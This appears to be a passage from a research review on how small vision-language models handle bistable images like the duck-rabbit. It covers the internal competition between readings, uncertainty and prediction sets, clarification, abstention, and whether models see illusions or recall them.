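The comparison with people also varies in quality. For most pictures it relies on three students in the United States, who reported seeing the Necker cube from above first only 11% of the time. A stronger comparison uses a 2012 study in which 70 people looked at eight versions of the Rubin vase. People favoured the faces when the two profiles were not uniform, and the vase when the faces formed a continuous background. The models favoured the faces whether or not the profiles were uniform, and did not favour the vase in the versions where people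 did.

### Turning the duck into a rabbit

In September 2026, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues took the opposite approach and studied one kind of picture in detail. They tested five models from the LLaVA family, all with a CLIP vision encoder, and ran a smaller set of tests on four other small models. The usual prompt was "List every animal in the image, each in one word." The researchers began the answer with "I see a" and recorded the probability of each possible next word.

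Because the duck-rabbit is famous, a model might recall it from training, so the researchers also made 50 new pictures with Visual Anagrams, a method that Daniel Geng, Inbum Park and Andrew Owens published in 2024. It uses a diffusion model, a program that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step to produce a picture that fits a description. For these pictures, the program estimates the noise twice at each step, once treating the picture as a duck's head and once treating the picture turned by 90 degrees as a rabbit's head. It then removes a combination of the two estimates, and the result can pass for either animal depending on which way up it is.

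The researchers generated 100 such pictures and kept the 50 that GPT-5-nano identified as a duck at one end of the turn and a rabbit at the other, in at least four of five attempts at each end. This check did not involve people and covered only the two end positions, so it is uncertain how ambiguous the pictures look to a person at the angles in between, where the models were most divided.

Rotation strongly affected which animal the models favoured. All five LLaVA models favoured the duck when the original drawing was at its normal angle, but turning it a few degrees made the rabbit more probable. Each model also switched from one animal to the other at a clear angle for between 37 and 44 of the 50 new pictures. Control images with a duck and a rabbit side by side produced no such switch, so rotation does not simply make the word "rabbit" more likely.

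A red circle also shifted the answer. The researchers moved a circle with a radius of 24 pixels around a picture 336 pixels wide. The answer "rabbit" became more probable when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth, and "duck" became more probable when it was near the beak. This pattern resembled a map of where people look when they report seeing each animal. All five LLaVA models showed it, but Qwen2-VL-7B and InstructBLIP did not show it clearly. The LLaVA models share the CLIP encoder, which is known to respond to red circles, and this may partly explain their results.

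Verbal hints also worked. "It starts with 'r'" made the rabbit much more probable, and "It's Easter" had a similar but generally weaker effect. After a first-letter hint, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the hinted animal a probability of 23% to 43% on the new pictures, but only 3% to 5% on pictures that plainly showed only the other animal. Given a picture of a rabbit and the hint "It starts with 'd'", the model moved towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" more than "duck". The hints could change its choice of words, but they rarely made it report an animal that the picture gave no evidence for.

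The effect of a hint depended on the model and the wording. The strongest first-letter hint changed the rabbit's probability by less than one percentage point in SmolVLM, but by roughly 10 to 40 points in the other three models outside the LLaVA family. Negative hints were unreliable. "It doesn't start with 'd'" had little effect, and "not Easter" did not reverse the shift towards the rabbit that "Easter" had caused.

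### One animal or two

Even when the two animals were almost equally probable, the models rarely named both. To measure this, the researchers found the eight most probable continuations of "I see a" and added up the probability of those that named more than one animal. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these made up about 10% of the total on the new pictures, at the angle where duck and rabbit were balanced. On the side-by-side controls they made up at least 98%, so the model could name two animals when the picture contained two.

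When the researchers began the sentence for them with "I see a rabbit", the models were also more likely to end it there than to add "and", even though they favoured the duck. Near the balance point, a small difference can therefore decide which animal a model names first, and naming that animal makes the other unlikely to follow.

A model might name only one animal because it treats the picture as one object with two possible identities. When the researchers asked how many objects were in the picture, all five LLaVA models answered "1" for the duck-rabbit and "2" for the controls. The researchers then tried a round design in which a raven and a bear occupy neighbouring areas, so that each can serve as the background of the other. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the probability of the answer "1", and the second is the share of probability for answers naming several animals,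 both in per cent.

| Model | Duck-rabbit | Raven and bear | Two-animal controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 88 / 7 | 18 / 51 | 1 / 98 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97 / 0 | 35 / 43 | 1 / 99 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 99 / 0 | 60 / 45 | 0 / 99 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 99 / 0 | 94 / 0 | 3 / 99 |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 99 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 0 / 100 |

For the raven-and-bear image, the three models that were less certain that it showed a single object often named both animals, while the other two never did. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and the relationship is not exact, since LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B usually answered "1" but still named both animals 45% of the time.

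The statement "There are two animals" could overcome the tendency to settle on one reading in some models. After it, LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B gave 37% to 56% of the probability to answers that named several animals. Several other models gave 13% to 19%, while Qwen2-VL-7B, SmolVLM and IDEFICS2 hardly changed. Because the statement supplies the number of animals, answers that name several may reflect the hint rather than a second reading of the image.

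### Where the two readings compete

Takatsuki and colleagues examined the language model's internal activity, because behaviour alone cannot show whether the encoder supplies one animal or both. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B for the main analysis. In this type of language model, each layer in a stack adds to the numbers in a running list, and the final list determines the score for every possible next word. Researchers can measure how much each layer's addition raises the scores for "bird" and "rabbit".

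Both scores rose sharply from about layer 20 of 32 and competed until the output. In layers 20 to 26, much of the increase came from attention to the image. Attention works through many small units called heads, each copying information between positions. Some heads copied from parts of the drawing that support the duck, and others from parts that support the rabbit.

The researchers also converted the vector for each image patch directly into words, a technique called the logit lens. Some patches gave "bird" and others "rabbit". When the researchers replaced the vectors for one animal with zeros, the probability of that animal fell almost to zero. This is much stronger evidence than the words alone that the model uses those patches.

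Rotation and the red circle changed the balance between these two groups of patches, and the final answer broadly followed that balance. Verbal hints worked differently, with little change in how the model used the image. Most of their effect travelled from the words of the hint to the position of the answer, mainly in layers 15 to 20. The researchers had expected a hint to change what the language model looked for in the image. To test this, they took the vectors that control this search from a run with an irrelevant hint, "It starts with 'x'", and put them into a run with a useful one. The swap accounted for only about 3% of the hint's effect.

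Simple addition could explain why a hint works only when the image is ambiguous, even if it hardly affects how the model uses the image. Suppose a hint adds 2 to the rabbit's score, and the only possible readings are rabbit and duck. The rabbit's probability is 1/(1 + e^g), where g is the duck's score minus the rabbit's. If the duck leads by 1, the hint raises the rabbit's probability from 27% to 73%. If the duck leads by 6, the same hint raises it from 0.2% to 1.8%. This resembles the roughly additive effects in people, although Takatsuki and colleagues did not fit such a model to their data.

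They also tested the link with counting. One patch at a time, they put the vector from the two-animal control into the run on the ambiguous picture. A few of these replacements made both "2" as the count and "and" after the first animal much more probable. Most of those few were not at the patches that represented the bird or the rabbit, so the number of animals seems to be stored partly separately from their identity. In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some replacements changed the probability of "and" but hardly affected the count, so counting cannot be the whole explanation.

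### Looking for both animals in the encoder

*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, June 2026) examined an earlier point, the layer of the CLIP encoder whose output goes to the language model. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B described each of 83 bistable images 40 times, producing 3,320 captions. For 38 images, the captions clearly favored one reading. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions gave neither reading, using phrases such as "a wireframe drawing of a cube".

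When Agate asked about those ten images with a question such as "Is this a cube viewed from above or from below?", the model always chose an answer. For seven images it gave the same answer at least 70% of the time, and for the other three, all Necker cubes, its answers were split almost evenly. Agate concludes that the information was available all along. A forced choice is weak evidence of this, because the answers of a model with no information about the cube's direction could also split evenly if it guessed.

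To look inside the encoder, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder. The numbers in a patch vector are hard to interpret one at a time, because a single number may take part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each vector **v** as a sum of a few of them:

**v** ≈ a₁**d**₁ + a₂**d**₂ + … + a₆₅₅₃₆**d**₆₅₅₃₆

Here **d** is a feature and a is how strongly it is active. (The formula leaves out a constant term.) At most 32 of the 65,536 strengths can be nonzero for any one patch, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific. A feature might be active on beaks, for example. Agate used unambiguous pictures to find 15 features that were more active for ducks than for rabbits and 15 that were more active for rabbits, then did the same for the other kinds of image.

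Both sets of features counted as active in 50 of 69 bistable images (72%), but the test for "active" was lenient. The rabbit features passed if their average activity was above the median for plain pictures of ducks. Up to half of those plain duck pictures would also pass, so many unambiguous pictures could appear to contain both animals. The 72% is therefore better compared with a baseline of up to about 50%.

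The results for each kind of image are more informative. Both sets were active in all 12 duck-rabbits, 13 of 14 Necker cubes and 7 of 8 young/old women. These counts would be unlikely if each image had a 50% chance of passing, but many of the pictures are versions of the same drawing, so they aren't independent tests. Both sets were active in only 7 of 16 Rubin vases and 1 of 4 Schroeder stairs, a staircase that can also be seen upside down, so neither result is evidence of two readings.

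The analysis was also sensitive to how the code ranked tied values. More than 99% of the feature values were exactly zero, and an earlier version of the code ranked ties by their row in the table. This produced about 10,000 to 15,000 false features for each kind of image, all assigned to the reading in the later rows. The scores looked normal, but Agate found the problem by looking at the pictures that supposedly activated the features.

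### Pushing the encoder towards a rabbit

Agate then changed the encoder's output directly, a technique called steering. The new vector is **v** + α**s**, where **s** is the average of the 15 features for the desired reading and α is the steering strength, which ranged from 0.5 to 16. The model wrote one caption for each image at each strength.

Without steering, the model described 11 of the 12 duck-rabbits as ducks. Steering towards the rabbit produced rabbit captions for two images at the lowest strength and four at the highest, which the paper reports as 33%. Seven of the young/old woman images had both sets active. Steering these changed the descriptions of the woman's hair and hat but never produced a caption that mentioned her age. For pictures with a hidden face, steering towards one reading raised its share from 30% to 60%, while steering towards the other left its share at 50%.

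Agate infers that the decision happens after the encoder, in the language model. This is plausible for the duck-rabbit, but the failure with the young/old woman has simpler explanations. "A woman" accurately answers "What is in this image?" without mentioning age. A better test would have steered the encoder while asking whether the woman was young or old. The chosen features may also represent hats and hairstyles that differed between the young and old women in the unambiguous pictures. Agate did not steer with random features, which would have shown how often any change of the same size alters a caption.

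### From small models to larger ones

Both studies support the view that the encoder passes on evidence for both the duck and the rabbit, which the language model turns into one answer. Agate found both sets of features in the encoder's output, and Takatsuki and colleagues found that removing patch vectors removed the corresponding animal from the answer. The encoder still influences the answer, because rotating the image slightly changes the balance of evidence it supplies. Support for this account is weak for two other bistable images, the Rubin vase and the Schroeder stairs.

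The two studies are not fully independent, because both include LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, and all the models whose internal activity the researchers examined use CLIP encoders and language models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. Larger and newer VLMs also pass image vectors to a language model, so the same kind of competition could occur in them. But their training and connectors often differ from LLaVA's, so there is no reason to expect them to settle on a reading at layer 20 or respond to a red circle as LLaVA did.

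The four models outside the LLaVA family also tended to report one animal and responded to rotation, which suggests these two behaviours are fairly general among small models. Takatsuki and colleagues did not examine the internal activity of those four. A large current model may recognise the duck-rabbit by name and list both animals from memory, which would reveal little about how it handles an unfamiliar picture.

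*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied a related conflict in three VLM families, using pictures that contradict general knowledge, mainly by showing familiar things in the wrong colour. The models answered from the picture by default. To answer from stored knowledge instead, they needed 2.5% to 4.8% of their attention heads, mostly in late layers. Competition late in the language model is therefore not unique to LLaVA, but the conflict in a duck-rabbit is between two readings of the same picture, so it may not involve the same heads.

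AmbiBench, a 2026 test set by Ma and colleagues, provides many more pictures for such work, with 2,238 ambiguous images according to Agate. Agate also reports that strengthening certain attention heads in InternVL3-2B raised accuracy from 29% to 42%. This fits the view that a model can have useful information it does not normally use, though InternVL3-2B is even smaller than the LLaVA models. *AmbiBench Metadata* lists nine kinds of picture, including bistable, hybrid and camouflaged ones, and gives reference answers such as "duck; rabbit" for bistable images. By that standard, an answer of only "duck" is incomplete, even though it resembles what a person sees at one moment.

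### One answer is not one percept

Takatsuki and colleagues limit their claim to reports, and warn that similar reports are not evidence of similar experience. The models also behaved differently from how a person could. When told to list every animal in the duck-rabbit, they gave only one because of how they processed a single fixed image. A person also sees one animal at a time, but someone who looked long enough to see the image switch could list both.

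Repeating the question does not create such a sequence. If a model gives the duck a probability of 70% and the rabbit 30%, forty separate captions would contain about 28 ducks and 12 rabbits, but their order would be random because every caption starts from the same image vectors. If fatigue contributes to switching in people, the chance of a switch depends on how long the current reading has lasted. Panagopoulou and colleagues used their altered pictures as a loose substitute for the passage of time, but a darker picture is a new input, so it does not reproduce a change of reading while the picture stays the same.

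A model that writes "let me look again" may not actually re-examine the image. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying? (2026)* tested this by swapping the image. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1% because the model kept following the reasoning it had already written. Accuracy returned almost to its original level when the user explicitly told the model to look again, so it could use the new image but did not do so on its own. Similarly, a model that switches from "duck" to "rabbit" during a long answer could be responding to its own text without looking at the picture again.

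A model that chooses which part of an image to enlarge next, as DeepEyes does, would look at images more as people do. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest testing whether DeepEyes's answers switch as it collects new views. They also suggest showing a model the duck-rabbit at a series of angles, first clockwise and then anticlockwise. If the answer changed at a different angle in each direction, it would depend on what came before, as people's perception does. This test would need to leave the model's earlier answers out of its input, because a model given its last answer may repeat it.

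## Whether a system can say that it is unsure

The small models in the last section usually named one animal, although the duck-rabbit can be read as either of two. A system could give a single answer and still signal doubt, such as by attaching a low confidence to it or passing the picture to a person. The signal is useful only if it appears on pictures that warrant doubt. It should also indicate the kind of doubt, because better training can remove only some kinds.

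### Doubt in the image and doubt in the model

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) uses the example of a program that checks ultrasound images for cancer to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first arises if, for example, the patient has an implant and the training images included hardly any implants. An expert could settle the question, and training on more images of implants would help with later cases. The second arises if the image contains too little information. Even an expert can't settle the question then, and the best possible answer is a probability. Researchers call the first kind epistemic and the second aleatoric.

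Weiss and colleagues call an image truly ambiguous if an ideal expert would assign a probability above zero to more than one class. The definition doesn't depend on the model's output, because a network can be unsure about an image that is clear to everyone else. They examined the 300 handwritten digits, out of 10,000, on which a standard classifier was least certain, and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous.

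The usual measure of a classifier's doubt is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A prediction of 100% duck has an entropy of 0, a 90/10 split has 0.47 and a 50/50 split has 1. One network's entropy does not reveal where the doubt comes from, but an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, can help. Its total entropy splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between them

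Here are three ensembles of ten networks, with the entropies in bits:

| Predictions | Average | Total | Members' own doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give duck 50%, rabbit 50% | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five are certain of duck, five of rabbit | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five give 90/10, five give 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the first row, all ten separately trained networks found evidence for both animals, which suggests that the image is ambiguous. In the second, the networks' answers depend on chance differences in training, which suggests that they have not learned enough to classify the image. The average prediction is the same in both rows, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

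This interpretation assumes that a network spreads its probability when an image is ambiguous, which people often don't do. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports a study in which people judged whether a statement followed from a text or a picture and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Their confidence was lower on items they disagreed about, but still fairly high. The answers of ten people glancing at the duck-rabbit could therefore match the second row of the table, even though the cause lies in the picture. Networks will do the same if they are trained to commit to one answer.

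### What a single label teaches

Most training sets give each picture one label. Suppose 70% of people see a cat in a blurred photograph and 30% see a dog, and the dataset records "cat". The standard training penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. The penalty is 0.01 if the network gives the cat 99% and 0.36 if it gives 70%, so training pushes the network towards certainty. If the penalty counts everyone's answer, it becomes −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The penalty is then 1.39 at 99% and reaches its minimum, 0.61, at 70%.

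In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected the answers needed for the second kind of training. They used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. About 2,570 people sorted 200 images each, giving 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how the judgements for each image were divided among the ten classes.

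Eight types of network trained on the spread of labels for each image did somewhat better than the same types trained on single labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set with zebras in place of horses and ibexes in place of deer. Confidence changed more than accuracy, with the networks becoming much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

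In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues further trained networks that had already been trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the fit to people's answers by cross-entropy, the penalty above averaged over images, where lower is better. For one design, DenseNet, it was 0.59 after further training on single labels and 0.32 after training on the spread of people's answers for each image. Training on the average spread for each class gave 0.39. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from learning which classes people generally confuse, and the rest from learning which individual images are ambiguous. The fit to the official labels became slightly worse, from 0.14 to 0.17, but accuracy did not fall.

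Using the spread of human labels also improved accuracy under a simple adversarial attack in five of the eight designs. It gave little protection against a stronger attack, which reduced accuracy to 1%, compared with 0% for single labels.

### Do networks doubt what people doubt?

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight networks with a single label per image and compared them with the people who labelled CIFAR-10H. On 50.4% of the images, all eight networks agreed while the people did not. They treat these images as a critical failure, in which agreement among the networks hides the ambiguity of the image.

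That figure is much less alarming than it looks, because careless clicks alone could produce it even if none of the images were ambiguous. An image counted as disputed if even one of about 51 people chose a different label, whereas only eight networks had to agree. If every person and every network gave an odd answer 2% of the time, whatever the picture, the networks would be unanimous on 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of images and the people on 0.98⁵¹ ≈ 36%. The actual figures were 83.5% and 35.7%.

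The correlations are better evidence because they take account of how divided people were. Across the eight networks, the rank correlation between a network's entropy and the entropy of people's votes was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H. It was 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+, where up to ten people judged the expression on each face. The networks' entropy therefore carries some information about human doubt, but too little to identify the disputed pictures reliably. Singh and Pakrashi note that the FER+ training labels came from majority votes, which may explain the closer match. People also disagreed far more about the faces, and that alone makes a correlation easier to detect.

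### Test pictures with two right answers

Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous pictures, so Weiss and colleagues built a generator called AmbiGuess. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. They trained each autoencoder on only two classes, such as 0 and 7, and forced them into separate clusters with a gap between them. Rebuilding an image from a point in the gap gives a digit that combines features of both classes. Another network estimates the probability of each class, and they kept only images whose two probabilities differed by at most 25 percentage points for the test set.

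The researchers made 10,000 test images of digits and 10,000 of clothing, and tried 16 methods that are supposed to warn when a classifier may be wrong. The table shows seven of these methods. A score of 1 means every problem image received a stronger warning than every ordinary one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Warning method | Ambiguous digits | Ambiguous clothing | Corrupted digits | Clothing shown to a digit classifier |
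|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Total entropy of an ensemble | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Surprise (DSA) | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Surprise (LSA) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Surprise (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The last four methods largely or entirely failed to detect the ambiguous images. The three surprise methods compare a network's internal activity with its activity on training images, and the autoencoder gives a warning when it rebuilds an image badly. All four detect unfamiliar images, but a blend of a 3 and an 8 is made of familiar strokes. Scores far below 0.5 mean that a method rated the ambiguous images as more normal than the ordinary ones. The second and third rows also support the entropy split, because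 on clothing images total entropy detected ambiguity well while disagreement was close to chance.

The experiment made this contrast sharper than it would be in practice. Weiss and colleagues included 20,000 ambiguous images in the training data so that the test images would not also be unfamiliar. The classifiers' two most probable labels were the intended pair for 95% of the ambiguous digits with that training, and for 32% without it. A system without such training may therefore be unsure about an ambiguous picture for the wrong reasons. The researchers checked 300 images from each set themselves but ran no wider test with people. Many of the clothing images are also overlays, such as a shoe on a bag, that no camera would record.

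*Do you see what I see?* (Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures closer to the duck-rabbit. Its dataset, Ambivision, has more than 200 drawings in which one animal is hidden in the body of another, such as a penguin in a horse. ChatGPT generated the drawings, and each usable one took about 150 prompts. The labels name both animals and give a box around each, the position of an eye and the direction of the gaze.

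Newen and colleagues trained five image classifiers on versions of the drawings with a mark around the eye or an arrow along the gaze. Accuracy rose by over 20%, more than with marks in random places. Supplying the gaze as separate numbers did not help. They also tested methods that explain a classifier's answer by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. These often highlighted the same areas for both animals, which is a weakness because the same pixels form the duck's beak and the rabbit's ears.

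RC Trust (2026), Newen's research centre, describes the models' difficulty with these pictures as surprisingly similar to people's, but the experiments tested only classifiers. They also did not measure uncertainty, because either animal counted as correct. A network that was certain of the penguin and gave the horse no probability was scored as fully correct. The labels could also be used for a stricter test that requires a system to give substantial probability to both animals.

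### Prediction sets

A classifier can also express doubt by returning several labels. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing how many, with a guarantee attached. It needs a trained classifier and some labelled pictures that played no part in the training. With 99 such pictures and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. For each picture, compute a score, 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
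2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new picture, return every label whose score is at most 0.70, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

A picture with duck at 52% and rabbit at 41% gets the set {duck, rabbit}, and one with cat at 97% gets {cat}. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, because the new picture's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking and so has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets will be larger.

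The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the new picture could have come from the same shuffled pile as the other 99. A threshold set on holiday photographs therefore carries no guarantee for duck-rabbits. The 90% is also an average. If a tenth of the pictures are ambiguous, the sets could contain the correct label for 96% of the clear ones and only 40% of the ambiguous ones, and still average just over 90%. A set with two labels can result either from an ambiguous picture or from a classifier that has learned too little to decide, and the set alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

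An image may have no single correct label when experts disagree. Suppose 60% of doctors would diagnose condition A from an image and 40% condition B. If the dataset records only the majority vote, the set {A} always counts as correct, even though it omits the diagnosis that 40% of doctors would give. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), by Stutz and colleagues, combines the experts' opinions into a probability for each label and draws several labels per image from those probabilities. The guarantee then covers the labels that experts would give.

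This weakens the guarantee, as *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. Labels for the same image are related, so they can't be treated as separate examples in random order. With an allowed error rate of α, the guarantee drops from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or from 90% to 80% in the example. To restore 90%, the user has to set α to 5%, which generally makes the sets larger. The method also offers no protection when all the experts are wrong.

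### Confidence in words

A VLM can state how confident it is. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. With an ambiguous picture, a tester has to choose what counts as correct before calling a model overconfident. If 60% of people see a duck in the duck-rabbit picture, then "duck, 60%" is calibrated against people's answers. But if the grader accepts either animal, "duck" is certain to be correct and the confidence should be 100%.

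Fog removes information from an image without adding a second interpretation. In October 2026, *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* tested very small vision-language models on images with simulated fog. When visibility was about 2 m, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 22% of the time on one task, with an average stated confidence of 90%. InternVL3.5-2B was right 26% of the time, with an average of 94%. When the prompt told the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear, Qwen's average confidence rose to 96% and InternVL's fell only to 90%.

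A model's internal confidence might be a better guide to its errors than the confidence it states. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) draws that conclusion from two small models shown degraded images. On foggy images, however, internal confidence also stayed high while accuracy fell to chance, so it is not reliable either.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers vary. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, found that this often fails, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. They made ten copies of each picture with a little random noise, asked the question once for each copy, and grouped the answers by meaning. If group k contains a share wₖ of the answers, and d is the distance in meaning between two groups, the uncertainty is

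u = Σ wₖ wⱼ d(k, j), over all pairs of different groups

Ten identical answers give a score of zero. If six answers are "pouch" and four are "bag", and the distance between the two is 0.5, the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24. The factor of 2 appears because the sum counts each pair in both orders.

Ta and colleagues tested how well each method separated wrong answers from right ones on VILP, a set of pictures that contradict what the wording of the question suggests. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stated confidence scored 0.521, where 0.5 is chance, repeated questions scored 0.535 and noisy copies scored 0.650. For Gemma3-4B, repeated questions and noisy copies scored almost the same, at 0.660 and 0.665. Noisy copies therefore help with some models, but even the best-scoring method misses many errors. The scores also measure error detection, whereas a duck-rabbit has two correct answers. Noisy copies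 still suit bistable images in principle, since turning the duck-rabbit by a few degrees changed which animal the LLaVA models favoured.

### Asking for clarification

Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. "What is the man holding?" has no single answer if the picture shows three men. A helpful system would ask which man or describe all three. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that models fail to ask because their training rewards answering over asking. They found that models learned to ask sensible questions after training on examples.

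In *AmbiSteer* (November 2026), Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues tried to get the same behaviour without retraining. They tested three open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on one set of questions that called for clarification and another that called for a list. Without intervention, the models almost never asked for clarification. An instruction to ask when the question was unclear raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate on ambiguous questions to 44%. They also applied steering, which Agate had used on an encoder, to the language model. Steering alone achieved only 3%, but steering and the instruction together reached 92%.

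Averaged over all three models and both sets, the combination produced a question or a list for 86.4% of ambiguous inputs, but also for 66.3% of clear ones, which was too often. Riedler and colleagues added a simple classifier that used Qwen's internal activity to predict whether an input was ambiguous, and reversed the steering if it was not. With this classifier, the rates were 73.6% for ambiguous inputs and 17.0% for clear ones, and the share of inputs handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%.

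The classifier was right for 93.8% of inputs in one set and 77.2% in the other, so a model's activity can contain signs of ambiguity that its answers do not show. Some of those signs may come from the wording alone, because the ambiguous questions in the second set are clear ones with details removed. Asking the user to clarify would also help little with a duck-rabbit, because the user has no missing fact to supply. The helpful reply is to name both animals.

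### The price of caution

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of w, an abstention a penalty of a, and a right answer no penalty. If a system is right with probability p, its expected penalty for answering is (1 − p)w, so it should answer only when p is above 1 − a/w. If the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the penalty for abstaining, the threshold is 90%.

The rule works only if p is accurate. On the foggy images, InternVL3.5-2B's stated confidence was 94%, so it would have answered and received an average penalty of 0.74 × 10 = 7.4 per question instead of the 1 for abstaining. An explicit option to abstain worked better on these images, but its wording mattered. Models chose it more often as their accuracy fell if it named the reason for abstaining, and some chose it much less often if it was only "I don't know". Another model, Smol-2.2B, abstained on most of the questions about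 clear images, which avoids wrong answers but makes the model nearly useless.

Whether Riedler and colleagues' classifier is better than constant prompting and steering depends partly on how many inputs are ambiguous. The classifier produces 49.3 fewer unnecessary questions or lists per 100 clear inputs, but misses 12.8 more cases per 100 ambiguous ones. If half the inputs are ambiguous, constant prompting and steering is better only if a missed ambiguity does more than about four times as much harm as an unnecessary question. If one in ten is ambiguous, a missed ambiguity must do about 35 times as much harm. That is possible with a medical scan but unlikely with a holiday photograph.

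Naming every reading avoids some of this trade-off because the user gets an answer without a further exchange, but the list has to be accurate. In Riedler and colleagues' test, a person checked 50 of each model's replies to ambiguous questions. For each model, 26 to 31 of those replies listed several possibilities and described them correctly, while another 9 to 16 listed several but got facts about the picture wrong.

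## Seeing an illusion or remembering it

A VLM can give a confident, correct answer about a picture from memory. Textbooks explain that the two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure are equal, so a model that recognises the figure can answer "equal" without comparing the lines. Its answer on the standard drawing doesn't show whether it compared them. To find out, researchers change the figure so that the remembered answer is wrong.

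### Illusions with the trick removed

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten famous figures so that they were no longer illusions. In the altered Müller-Lyer figure, one line is obviously much longer, and the altered duck-rabbit is an ordinary duck. Ullman calls these pictures illusion-illusions because the only illusion is the belief that they contain one. He also drew simpler controls, such as two lines without fins, and tested eight models in December 2024.

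The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, usually recognised the real illusions, but they also treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all of the altered pictures this way. That wording wrongly calls the altered pictures illusions, so the models' mistakes may come from the prompt rather than from recall. The answers to the plain questions are better evidence of recall, but they cover only one altered picture per figure. Ullman also scored them himself and assumed, without testing anyone, that people would make no mistakes.

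Taiga Shinozaki and colleagues ran a larger test, which included human participants, in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. They drew 28 genuine illusions of 14 types and 28 fake ones. A fake illusion keeps the elements that normally cause the illusion, but the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. For each picture, they asked which circle is bigger and which appears bigger. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75.0% of the genuine illusions and Claude 3.5 for 60.7%, compared with 62.5% for people. The researchers then checked each model on the fake versions of the illusions it had got fully right. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 14.3% of these and Claude 3.5 for none, while people made no errors on the fake illusions. In nearly every failure, the model was right about which circle appeared bigger but wrong about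 which one was, answering as if the picture were the genuine illusion.

The control images are stronger evidence of recall in GPT-4o than in Claude. When the researchers removed the inducers and left the real difference, GPT-4o's score rose from 3 to 11 of 21 pictures, while Claude's rose only from 0 to 2 of 17. There is little to recognise in two plain circles, so a general preference for answering "same" explains Claude's errors better. The choice of pictures also exaggerates this preference. A fake illusion counted only if the model had judged the genuine one correctly, and the correct answer there was usually "same". A model that always answered "same" would usually pass that filter and then fail on the fakes.

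### A dog with five legs

Models can also report what they expect instead of what is visible in pictures of ordinary things. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited pictures to give dogs a fifth leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and made similar changes to flags, chess positions and game boards. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five counted correctly on the unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, they were right 2.1% of the time on average, and 94% of the wrong answers gave the normal number of legs.

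The paper's main result, an average accuracy of 17.05% over seven tasks, makes the models look slightly better than they were. One task consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions, half of them unaltered. The models averaged 50.9% on it, about what guessing would give, and 11.4% on the other six tasks.

The models also differed widely on the illusions. GPT-4.1 was right on 92.2% of the originals and 5.1% of the altered versions, as a model relying on memory would be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 42.7% of the originals and 65.9% of the altered versions, so it can't have been repeating the textbook answer most of the time.

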